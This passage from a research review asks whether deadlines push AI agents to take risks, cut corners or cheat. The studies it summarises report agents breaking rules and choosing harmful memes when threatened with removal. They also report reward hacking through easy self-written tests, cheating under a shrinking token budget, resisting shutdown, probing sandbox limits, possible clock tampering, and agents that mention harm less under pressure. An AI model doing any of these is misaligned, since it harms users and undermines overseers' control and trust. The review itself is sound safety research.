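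This study doesn't isolate the effect of time pressure either, because its high-pressure tasks combine urgency with rules that block the obvious solution. The closest it comes is a single example in which the agent was given the same impossible journey without the urgent language. The agent apologised and said that no permitted route was available.

The main remedy tested, pressure isolation, keeps urgent messages and reports of failed attempts away from the part of the system that makes the plan. Under high pressure, it raised compliance by 9 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but by only 1.6 points for GPT-4o and 2.6 for Qwen3-32B. Stating the rules more prominently raised Qwen3-32B's compliance by 8.1 points but lowered GPT-4o's by 3.4. GPT-4o also did slightly worse when it had to check its own plan for violations first.

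### Agents that let the deadline pass

An agent can rush before a deadline only if it can tell that the deadline is near. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026) tested this by having pairs of agents negotiate a job offer in four, five or six minutes. One agent played the hiring manager and the other the candidate, and they bargained over terms such as salary, signing bonus and start date. Neither agent had a clock. The researchers imitated speech by counting each message as taking the time needed to say it at 150 words a minute.

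GPT-5.1-chat-latest, a model that ran ChatGPT at the time, reached a deal in 4% of negotiations when the instructions stated the time limit only once, and in 32% when every message also showed the seconds remaining. When the limit was a number of turns instead of minutes, it reached a deal in 98% to 100% of negotiations.

The agents had enough time to agree. Negotiations lasted 6.7 messages on average when the time limit was stated only once, and 99% of pairs with a limit of five turns reached a deal within it. The agents could compromise but did not act as if time was running out. They held out for better terms until they had no deal at all, which is the opposite of the failure that the SPAC comparison suggests.

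The countdown seems to have made the agents willing to accept worse offers. When they could see the time left, the odds that they accepted an offer were more than six times as high as when they couldn't, for offers worth the same to the agent receiving them. In search theory, even a faithful searcher becomes less selective near a deadline, and doing so was sensible here. The combined value of the final offers to the two sides hardly changed.

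The odds of acceptance were about five times as high with a six-minute time limit as with a four-minute one, perhaps because the agents had more time to negotiate terms that suited both sides.

In May 2026, Sehgal and colleagues checked whether the agents had merely lost sight of an instruction given at the start. They repeated the original limit in every message, without saying how much time was left. The table shows the share of negotiations that ended in a deal:

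| What the agents were told | GPT-5.1-chat-latest | GPT-5-mini | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The limit, once at the start | 2.3% | 19.0% | 40.0% |
| The limit, in every message | 6.7% | 16.3% | 47.3% |
| The time left, in every message | 23.0% | 28.0% | 68.0% |

Repeating the limit helped two of the models a little, but much less than the countdown did. In a separate test, asking the agents to work out the time left raised GPT-5.1-chat-latest's success rate from 1.7% to 35.7%, which was higher than its rate with the countdown. The same instruction helped GPT-4.1 less and didn't help GPT-5-mini.

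For GPT-5.1-chat-latest, a vague warning worked better than the exact number of seconds. Every warning used the same wording, which told the agents that the deadline was approaching and that they should act with urgency. An agent's behaviour may therefore depend more on how urgent its instructions sound than on how close the deadline is. If so, an urgent tone at the start of a long task could make an agent settle too early.

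The countdown produced a statistically clear improvement in five of the ten configurations Sehgal and colleagues tested. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never reached a deal with or without the countdown, so its results are weak evidence of how well it tracks time. Qwen3-8B reached a deal in about 31% of negotiations with its reasoning switched off, but in no more than 3% with it on, because reasoning used up most of the time. The study had no human negotiators for comparison, and people who hear a time limit only once may misjudge it too.

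### When the agent can ask a human

Agents in PropensityBench have no one to consult, but in Kawarada, Watanabe and Murakami's *GAIN* (2026), an agent can follow a company rule, break it, or refer the decision to a superior. The test has 1,200 business scenarios in hiring, customer support, advertising and finance, each with a rule that conflicts with the company's goal. In one, a software company has a rule against building custom features, but a large customer will leave unless it gets one. Some versions add a reason to break the rule, such as a threat from the customer, private encouragement from an executive, or a bonus for the employee.

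Without any added pressure, GPT-5 referred 31.3% of decisions to a superior. With pressure, it referred between 54.0% and 72.0%, depending on the kind.

The bonus is the closest parallel to a sponsor's promote. In the software example, the employee gets a bonus and a likely promotion if the customer stays, and a worse appraisal if the customer leaves. With this kind of incentive, people broke the rule 20.1% of the time, up from 10.9% without it. GPT-5, GPT-4.1 and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss broke it between 0.6% and 4.0% of the time. Gemma 3 and Qwen-3, which usually broke the rule without added pressure, did so less often with the incentive.

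This is evidence against the simplest form of the analogy, in which an agent cuts corners because the scenario offers it a reward. Kawarada and colleagues suggest that training discourages models from serving themselves. But a model has no use for a bonus, and a choice that benefits the employee personally may be easy to recognise as improper. A harder test would use a reward that the model had learned to pursue in training.

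None of the pressures in GAIN is a deadline, and the agent loses nothing by referring a decision to a superior. In a real task, the superior might take a day to reply when the agent has only an hour left, and GAIN does not test whether GPT-5 would still ask in that case. Breaking a rule is also not always a mistake in these scenarios. Kawarada and colleagues deliberately wrote rules that fit the situation badly, and the people who took the test often disagreed about what to do.

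### Falling behind in a race

In *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2026), language models played the technology race that Fernández Domingos and Han had tested on people, with versions for two to five players. The models differed widely. Over the first five rounds of the two-player race, GPT-5-nano chose the faster, Unsafe option 17% of the time, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite 83%, and people 56%.

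To see whether players took more risk when they were behind, Pham and colleagues compared choices by position in races with three to five players. These are the shares of Unsafe choices by two OpenAI models:

| Position before the choice | GPT-5-nano | GPT-5.4-nano |
|---|---|---|
| Leading or tied for the lead | 19.7% | 83.6% |
| In between | 30.4% | 84.8% |
| Last | 33.1% | 86.5% |

GPT-5-nano appears to take more risk when it is behind, while GPT-5.4-nano takes a lot of risk in every position. But the comparison counts players tied for the lead as leaders. All players are tied in the first round, and they stay tied if they all keep choosing Safe. The leading group therefore includes many choices from cautious races, which could produce GPT-5-nano's pattern even if no player reacted to its position.

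Players who like risk also tend to end up in front, as in the human experiment, which biases the results in the opposite direction. When the instructions described the company's executive as willing to take large risks, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 63.2% of the time when leading and 50.2% when last. Pham and colleagues think this reversal probably reflects which players reached the front, but they did not assign positions at random, so they cannot separate this explanation from an effect of position itself.

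Some models may also lose track of where they stand in the race, which would leave them unable to respond to being behind. In one check, Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that was not in the comparison above, recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time.

As in the human experiment, the players did not know when the race would end, so the results cannot show whether a trailing agent gambles more as a known deadline approaches.

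### The threat of removal

*MemeEconomy* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026) gives agents a target and a penalty for missing it. In each round, an agent reads about a news event, chooses a meme about it and picks an online community to post it in. Popular posts earn points. Some of the memes are harmful, for example because they contain slurs or present false claims about a public figure as fact.

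A harmful meme is also a gamble in the financial sense. It can earn more than any other choice, but the simulated platform removes it 30% of the time, and on average it earns less than the best harmless option. The agent is told that harmful posts may be removed, but not that they can earn the most.

In the high-pressure version, the agent must earn 50,000 points or leave the simulation. It also reads in its instructions that it has been falling short for several rounds and is to blame. All ten models chose harmful memes more often in this version, by an average of 14.8 percentage points. GPT-5.1 rose from 39% to 61%, and Qwen3-235B from 31% to 58%. GPT-5.1's exact percentages are consistent with 9 and then 14 harmful choices out of 23, so the size of the change for any one model is very uncertain. The direction is more certain because all ten models moved the same way.

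Sakib and colleagues then added the parts of the high-pressure instructions one at a time for three of the models:

| Instructions | Average rise in harmful choices |
|---|---|
| Higher target | 9.3 points |
| Higher target and threat of removal | 29.3 points |
| The same, plus a history of falling short | 14.4 points |
| The same, plus blame | 17.6 points |

The threat of removal had the largest effect, and telling the agents they were already behind did not add to it. But the numbers are noisy. With the full high-pressure instructions, GPT-5.1's harmful choices rose by 21.7 points in the main experiment but only 6.7 in this one.

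An agent's actual rank made no clear difference either. In a tournament where ten agents could see one another's scores, those above the median chose harmful memes 37.2% of the time and those below it 37.8%. Harmful choices were no more common in later rounds. The agents changed their strategy as soon as they read the threat, whereas the catch-up formula predicts that their response would depend on the gap and the time left.

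Losing a post did not seem to make agents more careful. They chose a harmful meme 63.3% of the time after a removal and 34.5% of the time after a round without one. Agents that post many harmful memes also lose more posts, so this difference is not evidence that removals provoked them.

The agents did become more sensitive to the odds under pressure. When Sakib and colleagues lowered the chance of removal from 30% to 20% for four models, harmful choices rose by 8 to 17 points in the high-pressure version but barely changed in the ordinary one. Agents that need a high score may therefore give more weight to a gamble's chance of success.

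Self-preservation does not fully explain the results. In another version of the test, three models advised a client instead of investing for themselves, and they recommended harmful memes 9.1 points more often on average. An agent that broke rules mainly to save itself should have become more careful once its place was safe. Agents may instead take the target and the threat as signs that the result matters more than the rule. That would still be dangerous, but it would not be risk-shifting in the strict sense, which requires the agent to act for its own payoff.

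The agents also mentioned harm less often under pressure. GPT-5.1 mentioned a harm or risk before every harmful choice in the ordinary version, but before only 43% of them in the pressured version. Its explanations were about as long in both versions, so shorter answers do not explain the change. Someone who relied on those explanations to catch bad decisions would have missed more of them when the agent was under pressure.

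A direct test of the fund-manager analogy would need to vary an agent's standing and its remaining time together, and none of these experiments does. The experiment proposed above for people, which keeps the shortfall the same and varies the time left, would be cheap to run on agents. It would need newer models, since none of these tests includes the strongest ones of late 2026.

### Running low on tokens

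An agent can run out of tokens as well as time. Tokens are the small pieces of text that language models read and write. A model's context window limits how many tokens it can work with at once, and some developers also set a token budget for the whole task.

Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, reported in 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 took shortcuts or left work unfinished when it estimated that its context window was nearly full, even if it had plenty of room left. This looks like lowering standards near a deadline, except that the model misjudged how close the limit was. The report describes a developer's experience with its own product, not a controlled experiment, so it cannot show how often this happens or whether other models do the same.

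Anthropic's April 2026 study of emotion concepts examined the internal workings of the same model. The researchers identified a pattern of activity linked to the concept "desperate" that grew stronger as the token budget ran down. When they artificially strengthened the pattern, the model cheated more often on coding tasks that it could not complete honestly. These results suggest that the pattern influences the model's behavior, but they do not show that the model felt desperate.

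Together, the two findings are not yet evidence that a shrinking budget causes cheating. The time limit in the coding tasks applied to how long the finished program took to run, not how long the agent had to write it, and no honest solution could run fast enough. To connect the findings, researchers would have to give agents the same solvable task with different token budgets and check whether a smaller budget strengthens the pattern enough to make them cheat.

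## From fund managers and sponsors to AI agents with fixed terms

A fixed term is a date or number of steps after which an AI agent must stop unless a person renews its task. OpenAI (2025) requires one in its Model Spec, which sets out how the company's models should behave. Before a long task, the user and the model agree on what the model may do, how much it may spend and when it must ask for approval. The agreement must also include a shutdown timer, and when it runs out, the model must stop until the user confirms new terms. In one example, a model planning a trip to London proposes a $4,000 budget and a 24-hour limit for making the bookings.

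### The case for a short term

Money, computing power and influence are useful for almost any goal, a claim that philosophers call instrumental convergence. An agent with an open-ended goal therefore has a reason to gather them. An agent with a short term has less reason, because it may not recover the time it spends gathering them. Suppose an agent can spend 48 hours obtaining extra computing power that then saves it an hour a day. It recovers the time after 48 days, so the effort makes sense for an agent with a year to run but not for one with a week. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) adds that short-sighted agents are more likely to give up power once they have finished with it.

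An agent with a timer can still have a goal that extends beyond its term, though. That gives it a reason to disable the timer or to set up something that will pursue the goal after the agent stops. The argument works best when the goal ends with the term, which depends on how developers train the agent.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) tested one way to do this, a training method called MONA. In reinforcement learning, a model tries actions and training strengthens those that earned a reward. Ordinary training credits an action with later rewards as well as the immediate one. MONA credits it only with the immediate reward and an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be.

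In one experiment, an agent wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that all had the same correct answer, so passing them took almost no work. Its measured score was high, but its programs did badly on a separate set of good tests. With MONA, the measured score was lower and the programs were better, because the agent no longer got any reward at the next step for having written easy tests.

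*Scheming AIs* (2023) argues that short-horizon systems could safely do even long-term work, as long as their supervisors can recognise good steps.

### Doubts about the case

With short-horizon training, an agent that learns only the plans its overseers understand will miss good plans that they don't. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, whose risks they considered limited. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that a crude version could produce agents that cannot plan ahead at all. *Scheming AIs* says that developers may not have enough control over an AI's goals to make them short-term, and that people may train long-horizon agents anyway.

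Others question whether the danger is large enough to justify the drawbacks. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that an agent may not pursue something even if it would be useful. Most people could use more money but would not rob a bank, even if they could get away with it, because they also value other things. An argument that an AI would seize power has to show that the AI cares very little about the consequences for people, and Thorstad finds that the leading arguments don't establish this.

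*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) argues that the evidence that agents resist shutdown is also weak. In the most detailed study, by Schlatter and colleagues, three of thirteen models usually avoided a shutdown that would have interrupted their task. When the instructions told them to allow the shutdown, resistance fell to 2% or less in two of the three. Google DeepMind researchers later eliminated the resistance by also explaining how to comply.

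A further objection comes from incentive theory. In *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025) show that an agent with few resources should be cautious if its horizon is long and gamble if it is short. A short term could therefore make an agent less inclined to gather power but more inclined to take reckless risks with the power it has.

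### Time limits in reinforcement learning

When rewards stop at a known time, the best action depends on how much time is left. Let v(s, k) be the most reward an agent can expect from situation s with k steps to go. Then

v(s, k) = max E[r + v(s′, k − 1)], with v(s, 0) = 0

where r is the reward for the next action, s′ is the situation it leads to, and the agent picks the action with the highest total. This is the same backward calculation that gave the searcher's falling threshold. The zero at the end means that nothing after the deadline counts.

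Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate the effect with a car stuck in a queue. At each step the driver can wait, which moves the car forward half the time, or overtake, which moves it forward 80% of the time but causes a crash 10% of the time. The only reward is for reaching the exit before time runs out. If the car stays put in the remaining 10% of cases, a driver one place from the exit has these chances of getting there:

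| Steps left | Wait now | Overtake now | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 50% | 80% | Overtake |
| Two | 90% | 88% | Wait |
| Three | 95% | 89% | Wait |

The driver's aim never changes, but overtaking, the dangerous move, becomes the better choice at the last step, or earlier if the driver is further behind. From two places away, it is already slightly better with three steps left, at 78.4% against 77% for waiting. Pardo and colleagues trained a small neural network on the full version of the problem. When the network was given the time remaining, it learned to vary its risks in this way. Otherwise, it could only learn one fixed mixture of waiting and overtaking for each position.

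An agent with a deadline can also learn to do nothing. In another of their problems, the agent loses 1 point for each move and earns 20 or 50 for reaching a goal. Like a SPAC that liquidates, an agent that knows it is too far away to arrive in time stays where it is, because moving would only lose it points.

### Testing the premises

The finance argument predicts that an agent will take more risk or lower its standards near a deadline if five things are true:

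- It gets a reward only for finishing in time.
- It can choose how much risk to take or how good a result to accept.
- Others bear the loss if things go badly.
- It knows how much time is left.
- It acts to maximise the reward.

Training can easily satisfy the condition on reward. Jiang and Tang note that common tests of agents count a run as successful if it reaches the goal, by whatever method. A model trained with that scoring would get no reward for honestly reporting failure. But developers can score the method too, and a model usually receives no reward after training. A deployed agent that rushes near a deadline must be following a habit or goal it acquired earlier, or responding to its instructions.

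Agents can choose how much risk to take and what standards to keep, and newer agents may use that freedom more. OpenAI reports that its earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they reached the limits of their sandbox, the restricted environment they ran in. A newer model built for long tasks often kept trying, and sometimes looked for a way around the restriction.

The condition on losses holds almost automatically. Jarne Ornia and colleagues imagine an assistant that earns points for satisfying a user and must stop if its total falls to zero. A moderate answer earns 10 points 90% of the time and otherwise loses 20, for an average of 7. A very detailed answer earns 10 points 95% of the time and otherwise loses 100, for an average of 4.5. But an assistant with 10 points and one answer left can't lose more than 10, so the detailed answer is worth an average of 9 to it and the moderate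 one 8. It therefore takes the worse gamble, and the user bears the rest of any loss.

It is less certain that AI agents know how much time they have left. In the negotiation tests, they often let a deadline pass unless someone showed them a countdown. Developers can easily add a countdown, so agents' poor sense of time may not protect against deadline-driven risk-taking for long.

The weakest premise is that agents act to maximise the reward. Jarne Ornia and colleagues gave five models $1 each and a choice between two coins in each round. The silver coin always paid $1, the gold coin won or lost $10 with even odds, and a model that ran out of money had to stop. Over three rounds, choosing silver every time yields $4, while choosing gold once and then silver yields $6.50 on average. Over ten rounds, choosing silver every time yields $11, while choosing gold once and then silver yields $10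 on average.

The three reasoning models, OpenAI o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, chose gold with three rounds to play and silver with ten. When told to think as little as possible, they chose silver in the short game too. Two models without extended reasoning also chose silver in the short game. Jarne Ornia and colleagues present this as an illustration, not a statistical result. The instructions also asked the models to maximise their expected return, so gold was the mathematically correct choice in the short game. The test shows that some models can work out when a deadline makes gambling worthwhile, but not that they would gamble with someone else's money unless asked to maximise returns.

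### Credit for an honest stop

Unlike a SPAC sponsor, who gets nothing for liquidating, an agent could earn a reward for stopping and reporting truthfully that it has not finished.

Suppose finishing is worth 1 to the agent and a shortcut works half the time, so the shortcut is worth 0.5. Honest work costs 0.1. It succeeds with probability 0.8 early in the task and 0.2 late, so it is worth 0.7 early and 0.1 late. The agent's best choice depends on the credit for stopping:

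| Credit for an honest stop | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Works honestly (0.7) | Takes the shortcut (0.5) |
| 0.6 | Works honestly (0.7) | Stops (0.6) |
| 0.8 | Stops (0.8) | Stops (0.8) |

The credit has to be above 0.5 for the agent to prefer it to the shortcut, and below 0.7 to keep the agent working at the start. The upper limit rises to 0.875 if an agent that fails early can still collect the credit later, because it then loses less by trying first. A developer will rarely know these probabilities, and a credit that suits one task may make an agent abandon a harder task it could have finished.

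The credit also fails if the agent can try the shortcut first and, when it doesn't work, claim to have stopped honestly. With a credit of 0.6, that plan is worth 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8, compared with 0.6 for stopping. Stopping is the better choice only if monitors catch more than two-thirds of the failed shortcuts and withhold the credit. Luo and Sun's sponsor had the same incentive when it lost nothing from a rejected proposal.

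Jarne Ornia and colleagues give a theoretical reason to prefer credit to punishment. In their assistant example, raising the penalty for a very dissatisfied user from 100 points to 1,000 changes nothing, because the assistant's loss is capped at 10. An extra reward for asking the user a clarifying question works once it exceeds 8 points. They prove that such a reward can always steer the agent away from a bad outcome if the safe and harmful actions never lead to the same visible result. An honest stop looks different from a finished job, so it meets that condition unless the agent lies about what it did.

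Giving an agent too much credit for stopping creates another hazard. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes an agent whose every reward is negative until it shuts down. It shuts down at once, which is safe but useless. Thorstad discusses a theorem by Thornley showing that an agent that prefers shutdown will try to cause it. An agent that gets more reward for stopping than for working might therefore break its own tools to make the task look impossible.

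Jiang and Tang's credit for a justified refusal affected the agents' scores but not their training. It would be useful to train copies of one model with different amounts of this credit and measure how often each copy cheats late or quits early.

### Extension on request

An agent that can ask for more time has an alternative to the shortcut. In the example, an extension that restores the 0.8 chance of success is worth 0.7 to an agent near its deadline, so it would rather ask than cheat. But if the person refuses, or the extra time runs out, the agent is again under pressure to cheat unless it also gets credit for stopping. SPAC sponsors face the same pressure when their extensions run out.

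Easy extensions also undermine the reason for a fixed term. An agent that can expect renewal has a longer horizon than its timer shows, and it has an incentive to exaggerate its progress to get approval. OpenAI's rule that the user must confirm new terms is a safeguard only if users check what they are confirming. The Model Spec warns that too many requests could lead people to approve everything automatically.

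One proposed remedy is to train agents to have no preference about how long they run. In work Thorstad describes, Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained agents that collected coins on a grid and could press a button to extend the game. They rewarded the agents for collecting as many coins as possible in whatever time they had, and for making short and long games equally likely. The agents learned to do both almost perfectly.

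Such an agent has no reason to lobby for an extension, but it also won't seek one when it should. Thorstad describes a game that lasts two steps, or five if the agent presses a button. An ordinary agent would press it and collect both coins. A neutral agent presses it only half the time, and would still press it only half the time if the longer game offered thousands of coins. No published test covered here tries either this training or an extension policy on language models that face a deadline and a tempting shortcut.

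### Limits on irreversible acts near the end

Pardo and colleagues' simplest problem shows why the last few steps should have special rules. An agent can stay where it is, or jump for a reward of 1 into a trap where it loses 1 point at every later step. The best plan is to wait until the final step and then jump, because the game ends before the agent loses any points. If a rule bans jumping during the last two steps, the best result the agent can get from jumping is 1 − 2 = −1, by jumping just before the ban, so it does better to stay where it is.

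The ban works because it lasts longer than the harm takes to outweigh the reward. If a bad software change causes trouble only after a month, a ban on changes in the last hour would just lead the agent to make the change an hour earlier. A strict ban would also prevent the agent from finishing many legitimate tasks that end with an irreversible step, such as sending a contract or publishing a report. A person could approve each of those steps, but a tired reviewer working close to the same deadline may not be careful.

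OpenAI takes a milder approach in its Model Spec. It asks models to prepare for a sudden shutdown before doing anything irreversible, for example by making a backup, trying the action safely first and recording how to undo it. These precautions help whenever an agent stops midway, whatever its motives. Automatic review may add less. In preliminary tests, Jiang and Tang had a checker examine each plan before the agent carried it out, which improved results by only 3.2%. They did not test whether stricter checks near a deadline would do better.

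Developers also need to prevent the agent from tampering with the clock. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* points out that an AI might stop and restart its internal clock, which would let it avoid the deadline and any rules tied to that deadline.

### A random or hidden end date

If an agent never knows which step is its last, it can't save its worst behaviour for that step. This works best when there is the same small chance of ending after every step, because the expected time remaining then stays the same and the agent has no reason to change its behaviour over time. If the end is equally likely to fall on any of ten days, an agent that reaches the tenth day knows it is the last.

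Random endings don't guarantee good behaviour. Suppose each honest attempt succeeds 20% of the time, a shortcut still works half the time, and the task may end after each failed attempt. If the chance of ending is 10%, an agent that keeps working honestly will eventually succeed 71% of the time, which is better than the shortcut. If the chance is 25%, honest work succeeds 50% of the time, the same as the shortcut. Above 25%, the agent does better by taking the shortcut immediately. Random endings spread the pressure to cheat evenly over time, so if the average term is too short, the agent will cheat from the beginning.

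Contract theory offers some support. Feng and colleagues describe a model by Varas (2018) in which an agent can work to find a good project or, at any time, pass off a harmful one as good. The best contract first lowers the agent's pay as time passes, to encourage effort. Later it holds the pay steady and ends the search at a random time. Under this contract, the agent never submits the harmful project.

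A language model agent that doesn't know its end date can't pace its work or leave time for a handover. It may also infer the date from its remaining token budget or the tone of its instructions. Jiang and Tang's results with pressure isolation suggest that hiding urgency from an agent can help. But the method requires a system in which developers can separate the planner from the rest, and Jiang and Tang did not test random end dates. A study could compare known, hidden and random deadlines of the same average length.

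### Rewards that depend on later results

Contracts that make a SPAC sponsor share in later losses seem to reduce the penalty for late deals. The equivalent for an agent is to delay its reward until it is clear whether its work holds up. If later checks exposed four out of five successful shortcuts and cancelled their reward, the late shortcut in the example would be worth 0.1, no more than honest work.

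Pardo and colleagues trained a simulated one-legged robot to hop, rewarding it more for travelling further. When it could see the time left, it learned to throw itself forward at the last moment to gain distance, and fell over. The researchers then changed the training so that the final moment also counted the reward the robot could expect if it carried on. After training in episodes of only 200 time steps, the robot could hop for at least a million.

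However, this gives the agent a longer horizon, which fixed terms are meant to avoid. An agent whose reward depends on next month's results has a reason to influence those results or how people measure them. In Farquhar and colleagues' experiments, the cheating that MONA had prevented could return when the overseer's approval depended on what happened afterwards.

MONA has the overseer predict whether the work will hold up, without waiting to find out. The agent then has no reason to interfere with later measurements, but it can still try to impress the overseer now. MONA might suit agents with fixed terms, because each step earns its own reward and no single deadline determines the total. Farquhar and colleagues tested language models only on two-step tasks, so we don't yet know how well the method works on tasks that take days and have real deadlines.

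### Is the analogy sound?

One can accept the mathematics and still doubt that fund managers and sponsors are good guides to AI agents. A sponsor wants money before anyone writes the contract, and the contract shapes how they pursue it. A language model has no such prior desire for reward. It learns from human writing and then from training that usually includes following rules and considering other people's interests. When Thorstad told GPT-4o to imagine that its sole aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, it refused to consider giving everyone tumours to speed up the research, even though nobody had told it not to.

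The agent tests also fit the analogy badly, because many agents ignored deadlines and those that cut corners after a threat did so immediately. Agents that rush may be imitating people in their training text, in which case payoffs would explain little of their behavior.

The argument doesn't require an agent to want anything. Pardo and colleagues' robot had no concept of winning, but it learned to dive for the line because diving had earned a reward. A language model can learn to take shortcuts late in a task in the same way, if its training often rewards them. The misuse in PropensityBench showed that a model's stated values offer limited protection.

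According to this reply, the analogy holds only if the training tasks had time limits visible to the model, shortcuts succeeded without being detected, and honestly stopping without finishing was rewarded less. A developer can check these conditions in its own training data, whereas an investor can't check a sponsor's private intentions.

It can also run the decisive comparison by training two copies of a model on the same timed tasks and giving only one of them credit for stopping. It should then measure how often each copy delivers a result worse than if it had stopped and honestly said so. A decline in quality near the deadline would prove little, because a sensible user with an hour left might also want the agent to settle for less.
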